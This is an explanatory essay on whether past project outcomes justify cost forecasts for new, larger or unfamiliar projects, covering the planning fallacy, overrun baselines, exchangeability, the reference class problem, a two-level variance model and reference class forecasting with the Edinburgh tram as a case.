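# Whether track records on familiar project types justify forecasts for new ones

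## What a track record is and what it is asked to show

In project planning, a track record is the set of recorded outcomes of earlier projects, compared with their forecasts. Governments, utilities and companies rely on track records when they judge a new estimate of cost, time or risk. They reason that if earlier estimates were accurate, the next one probably will be too. This inference is often sound, but it is harder to defend when the next project is much larger than the old ones, depends on untried technology, or puts the builder in unfamiliar conditions. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people forecast such projects. Planning researchers have collected data on how the projects turned out. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem when they treat test results from one model as evidence about its successor.

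Suppose a utility has completed twenty substation and power line projects, none costing more than $100 million, and seventeen finished at or under budget. The utility now wants to build a dam for $8 billion, and its managers cite this record as a reason to trust the estimate. (BC Hydro, British Columbia's public utility, was in roughly this position with its Site C dam.) The record is decent evidence that the utility can estimate and build substations and power lines. How much it supports the dam estimate depends on details the count leaves out, such as which budget the managers measured against, how much reserve that budget held, who drew up the estimates, and what a dam has in common with a substation.

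### The planning fallacy and the two views

Track records matter because plans alone tend to mislead the people who make them. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this the planning fallacy. People underestimate a project's time or cost even when they have seen many earlier plans slip. Their examples were scientists, writers, and engineers who estimate repair times at power stations. They thought wishful thinking explained some of the error, but people often made it even when underestimates were penalized.

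They thought this happened because planners concentrate on the details of the case in front of them and neglect what they know about how similar cases turned out. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so it looks safe to ignore. But if there are twenty independent possible mishaps, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Adding a margin for slippage rarely fixes the problem, because planners start from the original figure and stay too close to it.

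An inside view is a forecast that planners build from the details of their plan. An outside view is a forecast that starts from how similar past cases turned out, without predicting what specifically will go wrong.

The standard illustration comes from Kahneman's experience. Lovallo and Kahneman told the story in a 2003 article on executives' optimism, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retold it for project managers, and Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* gives the fullest version. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, when the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, each member privately wrote down how long the rest would take. The estimates ranged from eighteen months to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how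 comparable teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Yet his own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He had not connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one until Kahneman asked. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and accounts differ on whether schools used the book rarely or never.

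Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the outcome a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. Fox was working from memory, and a single case proves little. Experiments give firmer support for the planning fallacy. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes one in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. Although they were asked near the end of the academic year, the students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% of them ran late.

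The textbook team had a track record of a sort, since it had written two chapters and knew how long they took. Its members extrapolated from those chapters, which turned out to be easier than the ones that followed. This matters for the utility because a forecaster can consult past results and still be taking an inside view, if the results come from the easy part of the forecaster's own work.

### Cost overrun and the choice of baseline

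Cost overrun is final cost minus estimated cost, as a share of the estimate. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, add that both figures must be in constant prices, so that inflation is not counted as overrun, and that the baseline must be consistent. Using a percentage helps because, as Kahneman and Tversky had already noticed, projects with very different absolute costs may still be comparable in how unrealistic their plans were.

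The baseline is the estimate one measures against, and a large project usually has several. Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012), in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, tracked cost estimates for roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in the Netherlands. On average, the estimate rose 63.4% between the first estimate and the formal decision to build, and another 19.7% before construction began. The final cost was then 4.5% below the estimate at the start of construction. Those averages give the following figures for an imaginary project first announced at €100 million.

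| Baseline | Estimate at that point | Final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement | €100.0m | €186.8m | +87% |
| Decision to build | €163.4m | €186.8m | +14% |
| Revised budget at start of construction | €195.6m | €186.8m | −4.5% |

The averages do not all come from the same set of projects, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not describe a typical Dutch project. In this example, the builder could truthfully claim to have finished under budget even though the price had nearly doubled since the announcement.

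The size of a project's cost overrun depends on which estimate the cost is compared with. In 2005, when the Copenhagen metro was 95% complete, its cost was 157% above the budget ministers had put to Parliament in 1991–92 and 66% above the metro company's own 1994 estimate, according to *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls in Urban Rail and Other Infrastructure* (2013).

People who run projects tend to prefer a baseline later than the decision to build, and they have a reasonable case for not answering for costs that arose before they arrived. The managers of two Danish sea crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, objected to overrun figures that included design changes politicians had approved, some for environmental protection, before the project companies took over. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) replies that the estimate at the decision to build is the one to check if the aim is to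 find out whether the decision makers were well informed, because it is the one they had in front of them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues make the same argument against two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who favour the budget at contract award, but concede that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging contractors.

That seems right, and it is a problem for the utility, because its $8 billion estimate is for a dam that nobody has yet decided to build. If its managers measured the twenty small projects against budgets revised at contract award, the record covers only what happened after the designs had settled. Such a record would have missed most of the cost increases in the Dutch projects with usable data for both phases, where estimates rose before construction in 70% of cases and 62% of projects underran during construction.

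### P50, P80 and contingency

Setting a budget also involves choosing how much risk of overrun to accept. A project has a 50% chance of costing no more than its P50 figure and an 80% chance of costing no more than its P80 figure. British transport officials once told promoters of road schemes to add 15% to the estimate if they would accept a 50% chance of overrun, and 32% if they would accept only a 20% chance. A road estimated at £100 million would thus have a P50 of £115 million and a P80 of £132 million. Contingency is the money in a budget set aside for risks that may not occur.

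"Seventeen of twenty within budget" means little until one knows whether the budgets were set at P50, P80 or some other level. If the utility set them at P80, it should expect sixteen successes in twenty, so seventeen is about normal. If it set them at P50, it should expect ten, and the chance of seventeen or more would be roughly one in 780 if the outcomes were independent. The run would then need to be explained, either by unusually good building or by estimates that were more generous than P50.

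P-figures may be unreliable. Planners usually produce them by listing risks in a register, guessing the likelihood and cost of each, and running a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations of the risks and counts how often the total exceeds a given sum. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, point out that the output looks scientific but the inputs are mostly judgement, so the method is still an inside view. The Edinburgh tram's planners claimed early on to be more than 95% certain of staying within their funding, although data available to them suggested a 20% risk of exceeding it. The tram finished 52% over in real terms. Flyvbjerg and Budzier object that the planners had better evidence available. The overrun alone cannot refute the planners' claim, since costs exceed even a sound P95 one time in twenty.

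Contingency allowances are subject to the same anchoring as any other margin. Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors in 1987 that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that the tunnel cost 80% more than forecast in real terms, while an article by Flyvbjerg and colleagues says it cost double the forecast. Contingency also affects how to interpret an overrun. The Dutch estimates usually included it, so the Dutch overruns are the costs beyond those reserves.

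### Whose record it is

When people speak of a project's "track record", they may mean the outcomes of a class of projects, the outcomes of one builder, or the accuracy of one forecaster, without distinguishing between them.

The record of a class of projects, such as dams or urban railways, collects results from many builders. It supports a forecast for a new project in the class when little else is known about that project, and it shows how widely outcomes vary. Across 78 Dutch projects, the average overrun measured from the decision to build was 16.5%, but individual results ranged from 40.3% under to 164.0% over. An official who knew only this would expect a moderate overrun but prepare for a much larger one. The record cannot show whether a given builder is better than the rest, and it probably makes the class look better than it is. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that managers with bad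 results have a reason to withhold their figures. Managers who do release figures can choose whichever pairing of estimate and outcome looks best.

A builder's record is evidence of competence at the kinds of work it covers, but some of any good run is luck. Kahneman and Tversky observe that firms which did exceptionally well last year do less well, on average, this year. They advise forecasters to move a prediction towards the class average, and to move it further when the outcome is less predictable. They also discuss a publisher forecasting sales of a new book, which could easily fall outside the range of the author's previous sales, even though the earlier books seem the natural comparison. The utility's results on the dam could likewise fall outside the range of its earlier projects. Its managers may argue that their skill justifies a smaller allowance for risk than one based on other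 organisations' dams. Flyvbjerg and Budzier advise suspicion of this argument, because at the planning stage nobody has tested that skill on the project in question.

A track record can also be evidence about the forecaster. If final costs have stayed within an estimator's P80 figures about four times in five, that is a reason to believe the next one. But overrun compares final cost with the estimate, so a low overrun can come from efficient building or from a padded estimate, and you can't tell which from the overrun alone. A utility with cautious estimators and mediocre builders could have the same seventeen successes as one with accurate estimators and excellent builders. And if an outside consultant priced the dam, the in-house estimators' accuracy is no evidence about that price.

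According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, forecasters become accurate when they face frequent and closely similar problems, get quick and clear feedback, and have no incentive to bias the answer. Weather forecasters meet all three conditions. Average overruns are about twice as large for rail as for road, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute much of this difference to such conditions. Road builders get more practice, and rail promoters more often compete for discretionary grants that reward a low estimate. Someone who prices several substations a year is well placed to learn. The same person pricing a dam may be doing it for the first time, and under a pressure that was absent from the substation work, to produce a number that wins approval.

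### Larger, technically different, unfamiliar

A project can be new simply because it is bigger than earlier ones. The Great Belt link, a rail tunnel and two bridges that join eastern and western Denmark, cost seventeen times as much as the country's largest previous infrastructure project. Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Why Mass Media Matter to Planning Research*, puts its overrun at 55%, while management had said 29%. The link was new in other ways too. Its tunnel was the second-longest underwater rail tunnel in Europe, and seawater flooded it during boring. The utility's twenty earlier projects together cost at most $2 billion. A 50% overrun on the dam would be $4 billion, at least twice the cost of all those projects, so success on substations could not offset it.

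A project can be technically new without being especially large. DaimlerChrysler, Deutsche Telekom and the French firm Cofiroute had long histories in vehicles, telecommunications and toll roads when they agreed to start tolling trucks on German motorways in 2003. But none of those histories covered the software, and their developers were too optimistic about it. Tolling began in 2005, after delays that cost the government €156 million a month in lost revenue. For a technology without precedents, the class record is also inadequate, because the class contains few or no past cases.

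A project can also use old technology that is new to the place or the organisation. The worst overrun in the Dutch data, 164%, was on the Tweede Heinenoordtunnel, the first bored tunnel in the Netherlands. Cantarelli and colleagues think the added complexity of boring explains part of it. Dutch planners had no local record to consult, but they could have looked abroad, where engineers had bored tunnels for generations. Flyvbjerg argues that most projects are like this, non-routine for the people in charge but reliant on well-known technology, and that the outside view helps most with such projects. The dam fits this description because the utility's staff have never built one, while other utilities have built many.

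## How evidence about old cases bears on a new one

The utility knows how its twenty finished projects turned out and wants to know how the dam will turn out. Statistics can describe the twenty projects very well, but someone still has to connect them to the dam. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, complained that standard methods concentrate on the data and tend to ignore this connection. They described inference as a step from data on a set of units to a statement about one further unit, and asked what justifies that step. Their answer relied on exchangeability, an idea from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti.

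### Exchangeability

A forecaster regards a set of cases as exchangeable if shuffling the outcomes among them would not change the probability the forecaster gives the whole set of outcomes. In symbols, P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) is the same for every ordering of the x's. Three overruns can be distributed among twenty projects in 1,140 ways. Someone who regards the utility's projects as exchangeable gives them all the same probability, so for that person only the number of overruns matters.

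De Finetti proved that this judgement is enough to make learning from experience possible. Suppose a forecaster would regard any number of further cases as exchangeable with the old ones. Then the probability the forecaster gives to a particular sequence with h successes in n cases must have the form

P = ∫ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(p)

where μ is the forecaster's initial opinion about p. In other words, the forecaster reasons as if every case succeeds independently with the same unknown chance p, and past results are evidence about p. De Finetti's original proof of 1929 covered only yes-or-no outcomes, such as finishing within budget or running for a year without a failure. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) gives the general version, which also applies to amounts such as cost overruns.

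If the initial opinion has a convenient mathematical form, the probability that the next case succeeds, after h successes in n cases, is (h + a)/(n + a + b), where a and b are positive numbers that express the opinion. With a = b = 1, which treats all values of the success rate p as equally likely at the start, seventeen successes in twenty give 18/22, or 82%. As cases accumulate, the starting opinion matters less and the forecast settles near the observed frequency. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) presents this as a solution to Hume's problem of induction, the question of why the future should resemble the past. But *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger 2016) explains that this justification works only for someone who has already judged the next case to be exchangeable with the earlier ones.

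Treating the utility's next substation as exchangeable with its earlier ones looks reasonable. One can check whether the same holds for the dam by comparing two outcomes. In the first, a substation runs 50% over budget and the dam comes in on budget. In the second, the substation comes in on budget and the dam runs 50% over. Anyone who finds the second more probable does not regard the two projects as exchangeable, and so is not justified in applying the 82% figure to the dam.

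De Finetti called cases partially exchangeable when a forecaster is willing to swap outcomes within each type but not between types. *The role of exchangeability in causal inference* (2020) traces the idea to a 1938 paper of his. Huttegger's examples are medical trials with men and women, and tosses of two different coins. Mathematically, each type then has its own unknown chance. A long run of tosses of one coin can establish that coin's chance as precisely as one likes and still leave the other coin's chance uncertain.

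In his early work, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap took symmetries between cases to be requirements of reason for anyone who lacks evidence against them. On roughly this view, a forecaster who knows of no relevant difference between substations and dams should treat them alike by default. De Finetti instead considered exchangeability a personal judgement that already requires some knowledge of the cases. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) likewise describes it as an expression of what the forecaster knows, not a physical property of the cases. De Finetti also thought it inconsistent to use a rule while denying the assumptions behind it, as a manager does who calls the dam unlike anything the utility has built and then quotes the seventeen in twenty as its chance of success.

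De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, gave the example of budgeting for a new business whose likely conditions differ greatly from those of similar existing businesses. He thought a forecaster would obviously budget for the likely conditions, however unusual, because resemblance to past ventures does not count by itself. This is a fair reason to set a track record aside, but it can also be an instance of the planning fallacy. De Finetti required only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, and consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong.

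### One project, many classes

If the dam does not belong in the same class as the substations, it could belong in many others. It is a hydroelectric dam, a project costing over a billion dollars, a job for a public utility, and perhaps a structure on a certain kind of rock. Each of these classes has its own record of overruns. The difficulty of choosing among them is now known as the reference class problem. The logician John Venn discussed it in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach returned to it in 1949.

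*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives an example from the philosophy of law. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid for admission. The crowd includes ten boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts, and 33% based on the Canadians. (Taken literally, these figures imply that Alfred paid, because nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers if he weren't counted twice, and there were only ten. Slightly different numbers would avoid this.) The class that fits Alfred best, Canadian scouts, has no other members.

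Narrowing the class also makes its record less precise. Suppose that 30% of 300 dams finished within budget. The standard error of that figure, a measure of how far chance alone might have moved it, is under three percentage points. If only 40 of those dams stand on similar rock and their rate is the same, the standard error rises to seven points. If the class is narrowed again to the six of those 40 that had public owners, the standard error is 19 points, which makes the rate almost useless for forecasting the next dam.

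Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects all the major interpretations of probability, not just the frequency interpretation, which people often thought was the only one affected. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that forecasters cannot escape the problem by treating a probability as a degree of belief, because they would still have to decide which facts ought to constrain the belief.

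In project work, the choice of class can reverse a comparison. Here are the records of two imaginary builders.

| | Substations within budget | Dams within budget | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 83 of 100 |
| Builder B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 43 of 100 |

Builder A has a much better overall record than Builder B, even though B did better on both substations and dams. A's advantage comes entirely from having built few dams. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

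Splitting the data by type is not always right, as Lindley and Novick showed. In their example, 50% of patients who received a treatment recovered, against 40% of those who did not. Yet the recovery rate was ten points higher for the untreated among both men and women. The treated group looked good because it was mostly men, who recovered more often anyway. Lindley and Novick would go by the separate figures and withhold the treatment. They then applied the same numbers to plants, with white and black varieties in place of treated and untreated patients, high yield in place of recovery, and tall and short plants in place of men and women. Now the white variety seems the better one to plant, even though it does worse among both tall and short plants. A plant's variety can affect its height, so the extra height is part of what the grower gains, whereas a treatment does not change a patient's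 sex. A forecaster therefore needs some understanding of causes, as well as the counts, to choose a class. The two builders resemble the patients, because a builder's skill does not change whether a project is a dam or a substation.

Kailash Awati, who writes about project management, thinks old data can help people avoid repeating mistakes but cannot yield reliable probabilities. In *The reference class problem and its implications for project management* (2010), he recalls a manager who asked him to estimate some design work and told him, "You've done this before." He combined past data with judgement and added some padding, but his estimate was badly wrong because the job had unusual features that were not visible at the start. He argues that projects are unique by definition and that nobody can be certain the differences between them do not matter. He applies this even to reference class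 forecasting, the standard procedure for turning the outside view into a budget, because its users must first decide what "similar" means.

How well past projects support a forecast for a new one depends on how large the differences between them are likely to be. Awati is right that the choice of past projects for comparison is never certain. But the same argument would rule out life insurance, which works even though no two customers are identical.

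### Proposed answers

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works when one class contains the other, as the class of dams includes dams on soft rock. It fails for Alfred because neither the scouts nor the Canadians contain the other group. Reichenbach's advice also doesn't specify how many cases make a statistic reliable.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that a class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it would change the probability. If dams were homogeneous, knowing a dam's rock type or owner would not help predict its overrun. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody can verify homogeneity from finite data, since it concerns every possible way of dividing the class. In a passage that Lindley and Novick quote, the statistician R. A. Fisher had required only that the forecaster be unable to pick out a subgroup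 with a different frequency. A forecaster can meet this weaker condition, most easily by not searching hard for such subgroups.

Another option is to use a formal criterion to choose how to divide past projects into types. Under Akaike's information criterion, for example, a division scores better for fitting the outcomes more closely and worse for using more categories. Two analysts who apply it to the same data and the same candidate divisions will choose the same one. They cannot apply it to a division that nobody has thought of, or to a type with no past cases.

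Roth and Tolbert's own answer applies to organisations that make many forecasts. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will be readmitted. Both match the average outcomes in every group the hospital has checked, but they disagree about 1,000 patients. The first model predicts that 30% of them will be readmitted, and the second predicts 10%. Those 1,000 patients are a reference class. If 280 of them return, the second model was wrong about them, and the hospital can correct it. By repeating this, the hospital can remove any widespread disagreement between models that seem equally well supported. Roth and Tolbert do not claim that this helps with a single forecast. A utility estimating the cost of one dam has no group of 1,000 cases to test two conflicting estimates, and it will learn only one outcome, after it has spent the money.

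### A two-level model

All these answers pick one class and ignore the others. Statisticians often take a less drastic approach, called a hierarchical model, which lets the types differ and estimates by how much. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, a 2022 post, explains that the more the groups vary relative to the uncertainty in each group's estimate, the less the model pulls each estimate towards the common average.

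A simple model for project costs has two levels. Let y be the natural logarithm of the ratio of final cost to estimated cost. Then y is 0 for a project that finishes exactly on its estimate, about 0.10 for one that runs 10% over, and about 0.69 for one that costs double. On this scale, doubling and halving are equal changes in opposite directions. At the lower level, projects of one type vary around that type's average y with standard deviation s. At the upper level, the new type's average differs from the old type's by an unknown amount. The forecaster's uncertainty about that amount has standard deviation t, and t² is the between-type variance.

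Someone who forecasts the new project from n projects of the old type can be wrong for three reasons. The old average may be slightly off because it comes from only n cases, which contributes a variance of s²/n. The new project will have its own good or bad luck, which contributes s² if the new type scatters as much as the old. And the two types may differ on average, which contributes t². If these errors are independent, their variances add:

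variance of the forecast = s²/n + s² + t²

More past cases reduce only s²/n.

Suppose a builder is budgeting a new project and has forty past projects whose average y is 0, so its estimates were typically right. If s is 0.10, about two-thirds of those projects finished between 10% under and 11% over the estimate. If the new project is of the same type, t = 0, so the variance is 0.00025 + 0.01 = 0.01025 and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.101. On a normal curve, 80% of outcomes fall below the average plus 0.84 standard deviations, so the P80 is e^(0.84 × 0.101), or about 1.09, times the estimate.

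If the project is of a new type and t = 0.35, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the new type's average lies between 30% under and 42% over. The variance becomes 0.13275, of which t² makes up 92%, and the P80 rises to about 36% above the estimate. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of t and for a record ten times as long. The last column applies the forty-case figure to an estimate of $8 billion.

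| t | P80 above estimate, 40 past cases | P80 above estimate, 400 past cases | P80 for an $8 billion estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9% | 8.8% | $8.7 billion |
| 0.10 | 12.7% | 12.6% | $9.0 billion |
| 0.20 | 20.8% | 20.7% | $9.7 billion |
| 0.35 | 35.9% | 35.9% | $10.9 billion |
| 0.50 | 53.6% | 53.6% | $12.3 billion |

With t = 0.35, the extra 360 cases would lower the P80 on the $8 billion project by about $3 million. Raising t from 0 to 0.35 increases the P80 by more than $2 billion. A long record of substations can therefore make a forecaster very sure about substations but barely change what it is reasonable to believe about a dam.

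The P50 equals the estimate in every row because the model treats the new type as equally likely to be better or worse than the old. That assumption is often too optimistic. In a 1972 discussion of hierarchical models, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne doubted that anyone could realistically treat schools as exchangeable when existing records showed that they differed widely. His objection holds when the records show which way the difference goes. Wide variation alone is not a problem, because the variance t² allows for differences of unknown direction. If overruns tend to be larger on dams than on substations, the forecaster has to move the centre of the forecast as well as widen it. Moving it up by 0.20 while keeping t at 0.35 puts the P50 at 22% above the estimate and the P80 at 66% above.

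### Where a value for t comes from

The best evidence about t would come from earlier moves between types. A builder that has gone from substations to wind farms, and from wind farms to gas plants, can compare its average y before and after each move. Few builders have moved often enough to estimate t precisely. Suppose one has moved three times, measured each shift in average y exactly, and calculated a t of 0.35. A standard 95% confidence interval for t would then run from about 0.2 to 1.3. The P80 would be 21% above the estimate at the low end and three times the estimate at the high end. Other companies' moves would help, although companies that failed because they moved may have left no records.

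A table of average overruns for many project types can also help. The gap between rail and road overruns already suggests that t is not zero in infrastructure. If type averages scatter around the common average with a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √2, or about 0.35. With many types on record, a forecaster would therefore do better to forecast from the common average, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.25, than from the one type the builder knows.

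Without such data, the forecaster can ask experts. If engineers are 80% sure that dams of this kind would average between 36% under and 57% over their estimates, that range implies a t of 0.35. But the engineers may be the same planners whose optimism the record was supposed to correct, and people who neglect what could go wrong with a plan will probably also give too narrow a range for it.

Sometimes nobody has either data or a trustworthy opinion. In *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993) argued that judgements of similarity are more basic than judgements of probability and underlie all statistical work. They asked how far such judgements can rest on data and how far they must rest on "pure faith". For a first move into a new type, they rest in large part on faith. Leaving t out of the calculation in that case sets it to zero. This assumes that the new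 type's average is exactly the same as the old one's, which is the strongest assumption available.

A better response is to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the utility's board would cancel the $8 billion dam if its P80 were above $10 billion. With s and n as before, the P80 reaches $10 billion when t is about 0.25. The board then only needs to decide whether it is confident that dams and substations differ, on average, by less than that. If it has no basis for an opinion, it should not present the P80 as established by the track record. It could also look for the records of other utilities' dams, which would be cases of the right type, though by different builders.

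### Shared causes and partial transfer

The utility's managers could fairly reply that the same estimators, procurement staff and managers may price the dam, write its contracts and control its spending. If those people and their methods explain why the substations went well, some of the success should carry over.

De Finetti's account allows a forecaster who considers two coins similar but not identical to use tosses of one to make predictions about the other. The forecaster starts with linked opinions about the two coins' chances of landing heads, so learning that one favours heads makes the forecaster more confident that the other does too. Huttegger describes this as a form of reasoning by analogy. For builders, familiar and new projects are linked by whatever causes affect the results of both.

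How much carries over depends on how much of the good record those causes explain. Suppose dams by all builders average a y of 0.30, which is 35% over, and this utility's substations have averaged 0.20 lower than other builders', over enough projects to rule out luck. If the whole advantage came from staff and methods that will do equally well on the dam, the forecast for the dam falls to 0.10, or 11% over. The forecast is 22% over if half the advantage came from them, and stays at 35% over if none did. A utility with standard designs and easy sites might have an excellent substation record, very little of which would carry over to a dam.

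The managers therefore have to identify the causes of their record and show that those causes will be present on the dam. Careful cost control might plausibly carry over, unlike an estimator's knowledge of transformer prices. Shared causes can also do harm. A team that habitually investigates sites late may have little trouble on substations, where the ground matters less, but serious trouble on a dam.

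Even where some transfer is reasonable, its influence should be brief. Huttegger notes that direct evidence about one coin soon replaces the influence of the other. In the two-level model with s = 0.10 and t = 0.35, the builder's first finished project of the new type should get about 92% of the weight in a revised estimate of that type's average, and the forty old projects together should get 8%. The P80 for the next project of that type would then be about 12% above the revised P50, compared with 36% before.

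## Reference class forecasting: the procedure and its accuracy

In reference class forecasting, the forecaster treats the new project as one more case from a class of finished projects and raises the planners' estimate by a margin taken from that class's history. In the two-level model, this means setting t to zero, which is a mild assumption when forecasting a motorway from other motorways. Most of the evidence on the method's accuracy comes from such cases.

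### The procedure

Bent Flyvbjerg, the planning researcher who first put the method into practice, divides it into three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects, broad enough for statistical analysis but narrow enough that the projects are comparable to the new one. The forecaster then works out how overruns are distributed in that class, and finally places the new project in that distribution.

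Britain adopted the method first. In 2003 the Treasury told government departments to correct for optimism with data from past projects, and the Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to supply the data. They sorted transport projects into classes within which the risk of cost overrun looked statistically similar. The road class had 172 completed projects. An official decides what risk of overrun is acceptable, then looks up the percentage overrun that only that share of projects in the class exceeded. This percentage, called the uplift, is added to the estimate. Flyvbjerg's uplifts are in constant prices and apply to estimates made at the decision to build.

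| Class | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun (P50) | Uplift for a 20% risk (P80) |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

At P80, which means a 20% risk of overrun, a metro estimated at £300 million needs a budget of £471 million. Flyvbjerg's paper gives £504 million, which matches the 68% uplift for a 10% risk. For buildings and IT systems, Flyvbjerg and Cowi had only ranges from an earlier consultancy study, not distributions, and the range for IT was 10% to 200%.

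Flyvbjerg recommends P50 for an investor with many projects, whose savings on some can pay for overruns on others, and P80 or higher for a project that has no other source of money. P50 is slightly too low even for the investor with many projects, because a few very large overruns pull the average above the midpoint. Roads overran by 20.4% on average, while the P50 uplift is 15%, so a department that budgeted every road at P50 should expect to overspend by about 5% in total (1.204 ÷ 1.15 = 1.047).

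The forecaster may then adjust the uplift for the project at hand, but only on evidence. The forecaster may lower it if there is evidence that this project's planners estimate significantly better than the planners of the projects in the class did, and should raise it if there is evidence that they estimate worse.

Reference class forecasting still relies partly on the inside view, because it multiplies the planners' own estimate by an uplift. Two teams that estimate different costs for the same tramway will therefore get different forecasts from the same class.

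### The Edinburgh tram

The engineering firm Ove Arup made the first recorded use of the uplifts in October 2004, when it reviewed the business case for Line 2 of the planned Edinburgh tram for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup thought this estimate looked rigorously prepared, but when it applied the rail uplifts to the base cost, it got £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. Judging by other rail projects, the promoter had less than an even chance of staying within £320 million.

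Arup suspected that even £400 million was too low. The uplifts were meant for estimates made at the decision to build, and Line 2 had not yet reached an outline business case, so its costs had more time to grow. The guidance allowed a smaller uplift if a promoter could show that it controlled risk better, for example through advanced risk analysis, but Arup found that nobody had done one for Line 2.

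It is also unclear whether the uplift should be applied to the base cost. Under British guidelines, overrun is measured against an estimate that includes contingency, according to *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021). If the budgets for the projects in the rail class also included contingency, their overruns came on top of it, and the uplift should be applied to an estimate that includes it. Applying the P80 uplift to the promoter's full £320 million gives about £500 million, which is too high because part of the £64 million was already an allowance for optimism. The consistent figure lies between £400 million and £500 million, depending on how much of the £64 million was for optimism.

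Nobody can check these forecasts directly, because the city never built Line 2 as a separate project. It combined parts of the two planned lines into one scheme and opened a shortened version. The 52% overrun that Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculated is for that scheme, measured against its own budget. This is a bad but ordinary result for rail, since it falls between the P50 and P80 uplifts and perhaps three in ten of the railways in the class did worse. The city also got less tramway than planned, so a like-for-like comparison would give a larger overrun.

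The outcome supports Arup's main conclusion, that the promoters were too optimistic and could have known it from data available in 2004. It is weak evidence about whether 57% was the right uplift, because a single overrun of 52% would also be unsurprising if the true P80 were 45% or 80%.

### Tests of accuracy

A proper test of reference class forecasting needs many projects budgeted with the method before anyone knew the results. Park assembled the best available set, 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. They finished 5% over budget on average. In a study the Treasury had commissioned in 2002, 50 large public projects averaged 38% over budget. Park concludes that the method has brought notable improvements.

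The fall in overruns from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the method's effect. Of Park's 39 projects, 35 were roads, while the earlier 50 came from public procurement in general. Roads in Flyvbjerg's data had overrun by only 20.4% before uplifts were introduced. Adding 15% to every estimate, with no other change, would have reduced that to 4.7%, which is what Park's roads averaged. Such a close match is partly chance, since the standard error of the average for 35 roads is nearly seven percentage points. Still, the simplest reading is that British roads continued to exceed their planners' estimates by about as much as before, and that budgets now allowed for it. That counts as success for a forecasting method, but it does not mean that roads became cheaper to build.

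Park also checked how often projects stayed within budget. The British budgets were set at P50, and 62% of projects stayed within them. With 39 projects, a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in ten. Park compared these with 68 American projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation and aimed for 70% certainty of staying within budget. Only 53% did, a shortfall too large to attribute to chance. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the same 70% level, the British projects came in 4.7% under budget on average, while the American ones came in 7.7% over. For roads alone, the difference was weaker (p = 0.085). The two countries differ in more than their forecasting methods, so some of the gap may have other causes.

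The British results also varied widely, from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points against 27 for the American projects. We should expect this variation, because an uplift multiplies every budget in a class by the same number. It can correct the average but can't predict which road will go far over budget. Park's data leave out cancelled projects and any cost growth before the design was complete.

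Most other tests are hindcasts, in which researchers calculate what the method would have predicted for finished projects. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which projects the final cost from spending and progress so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. The comparison used one construction project and four possible classes, from construction in general down to office finishing works, and the method performed best only when the class was similar enough to the project. One of the three criteria was stability, which strongly favors a forecast made once and never revised. A year later, the same two researchers repeated the comparison on 23 completed construction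 projects and got the same ranking.

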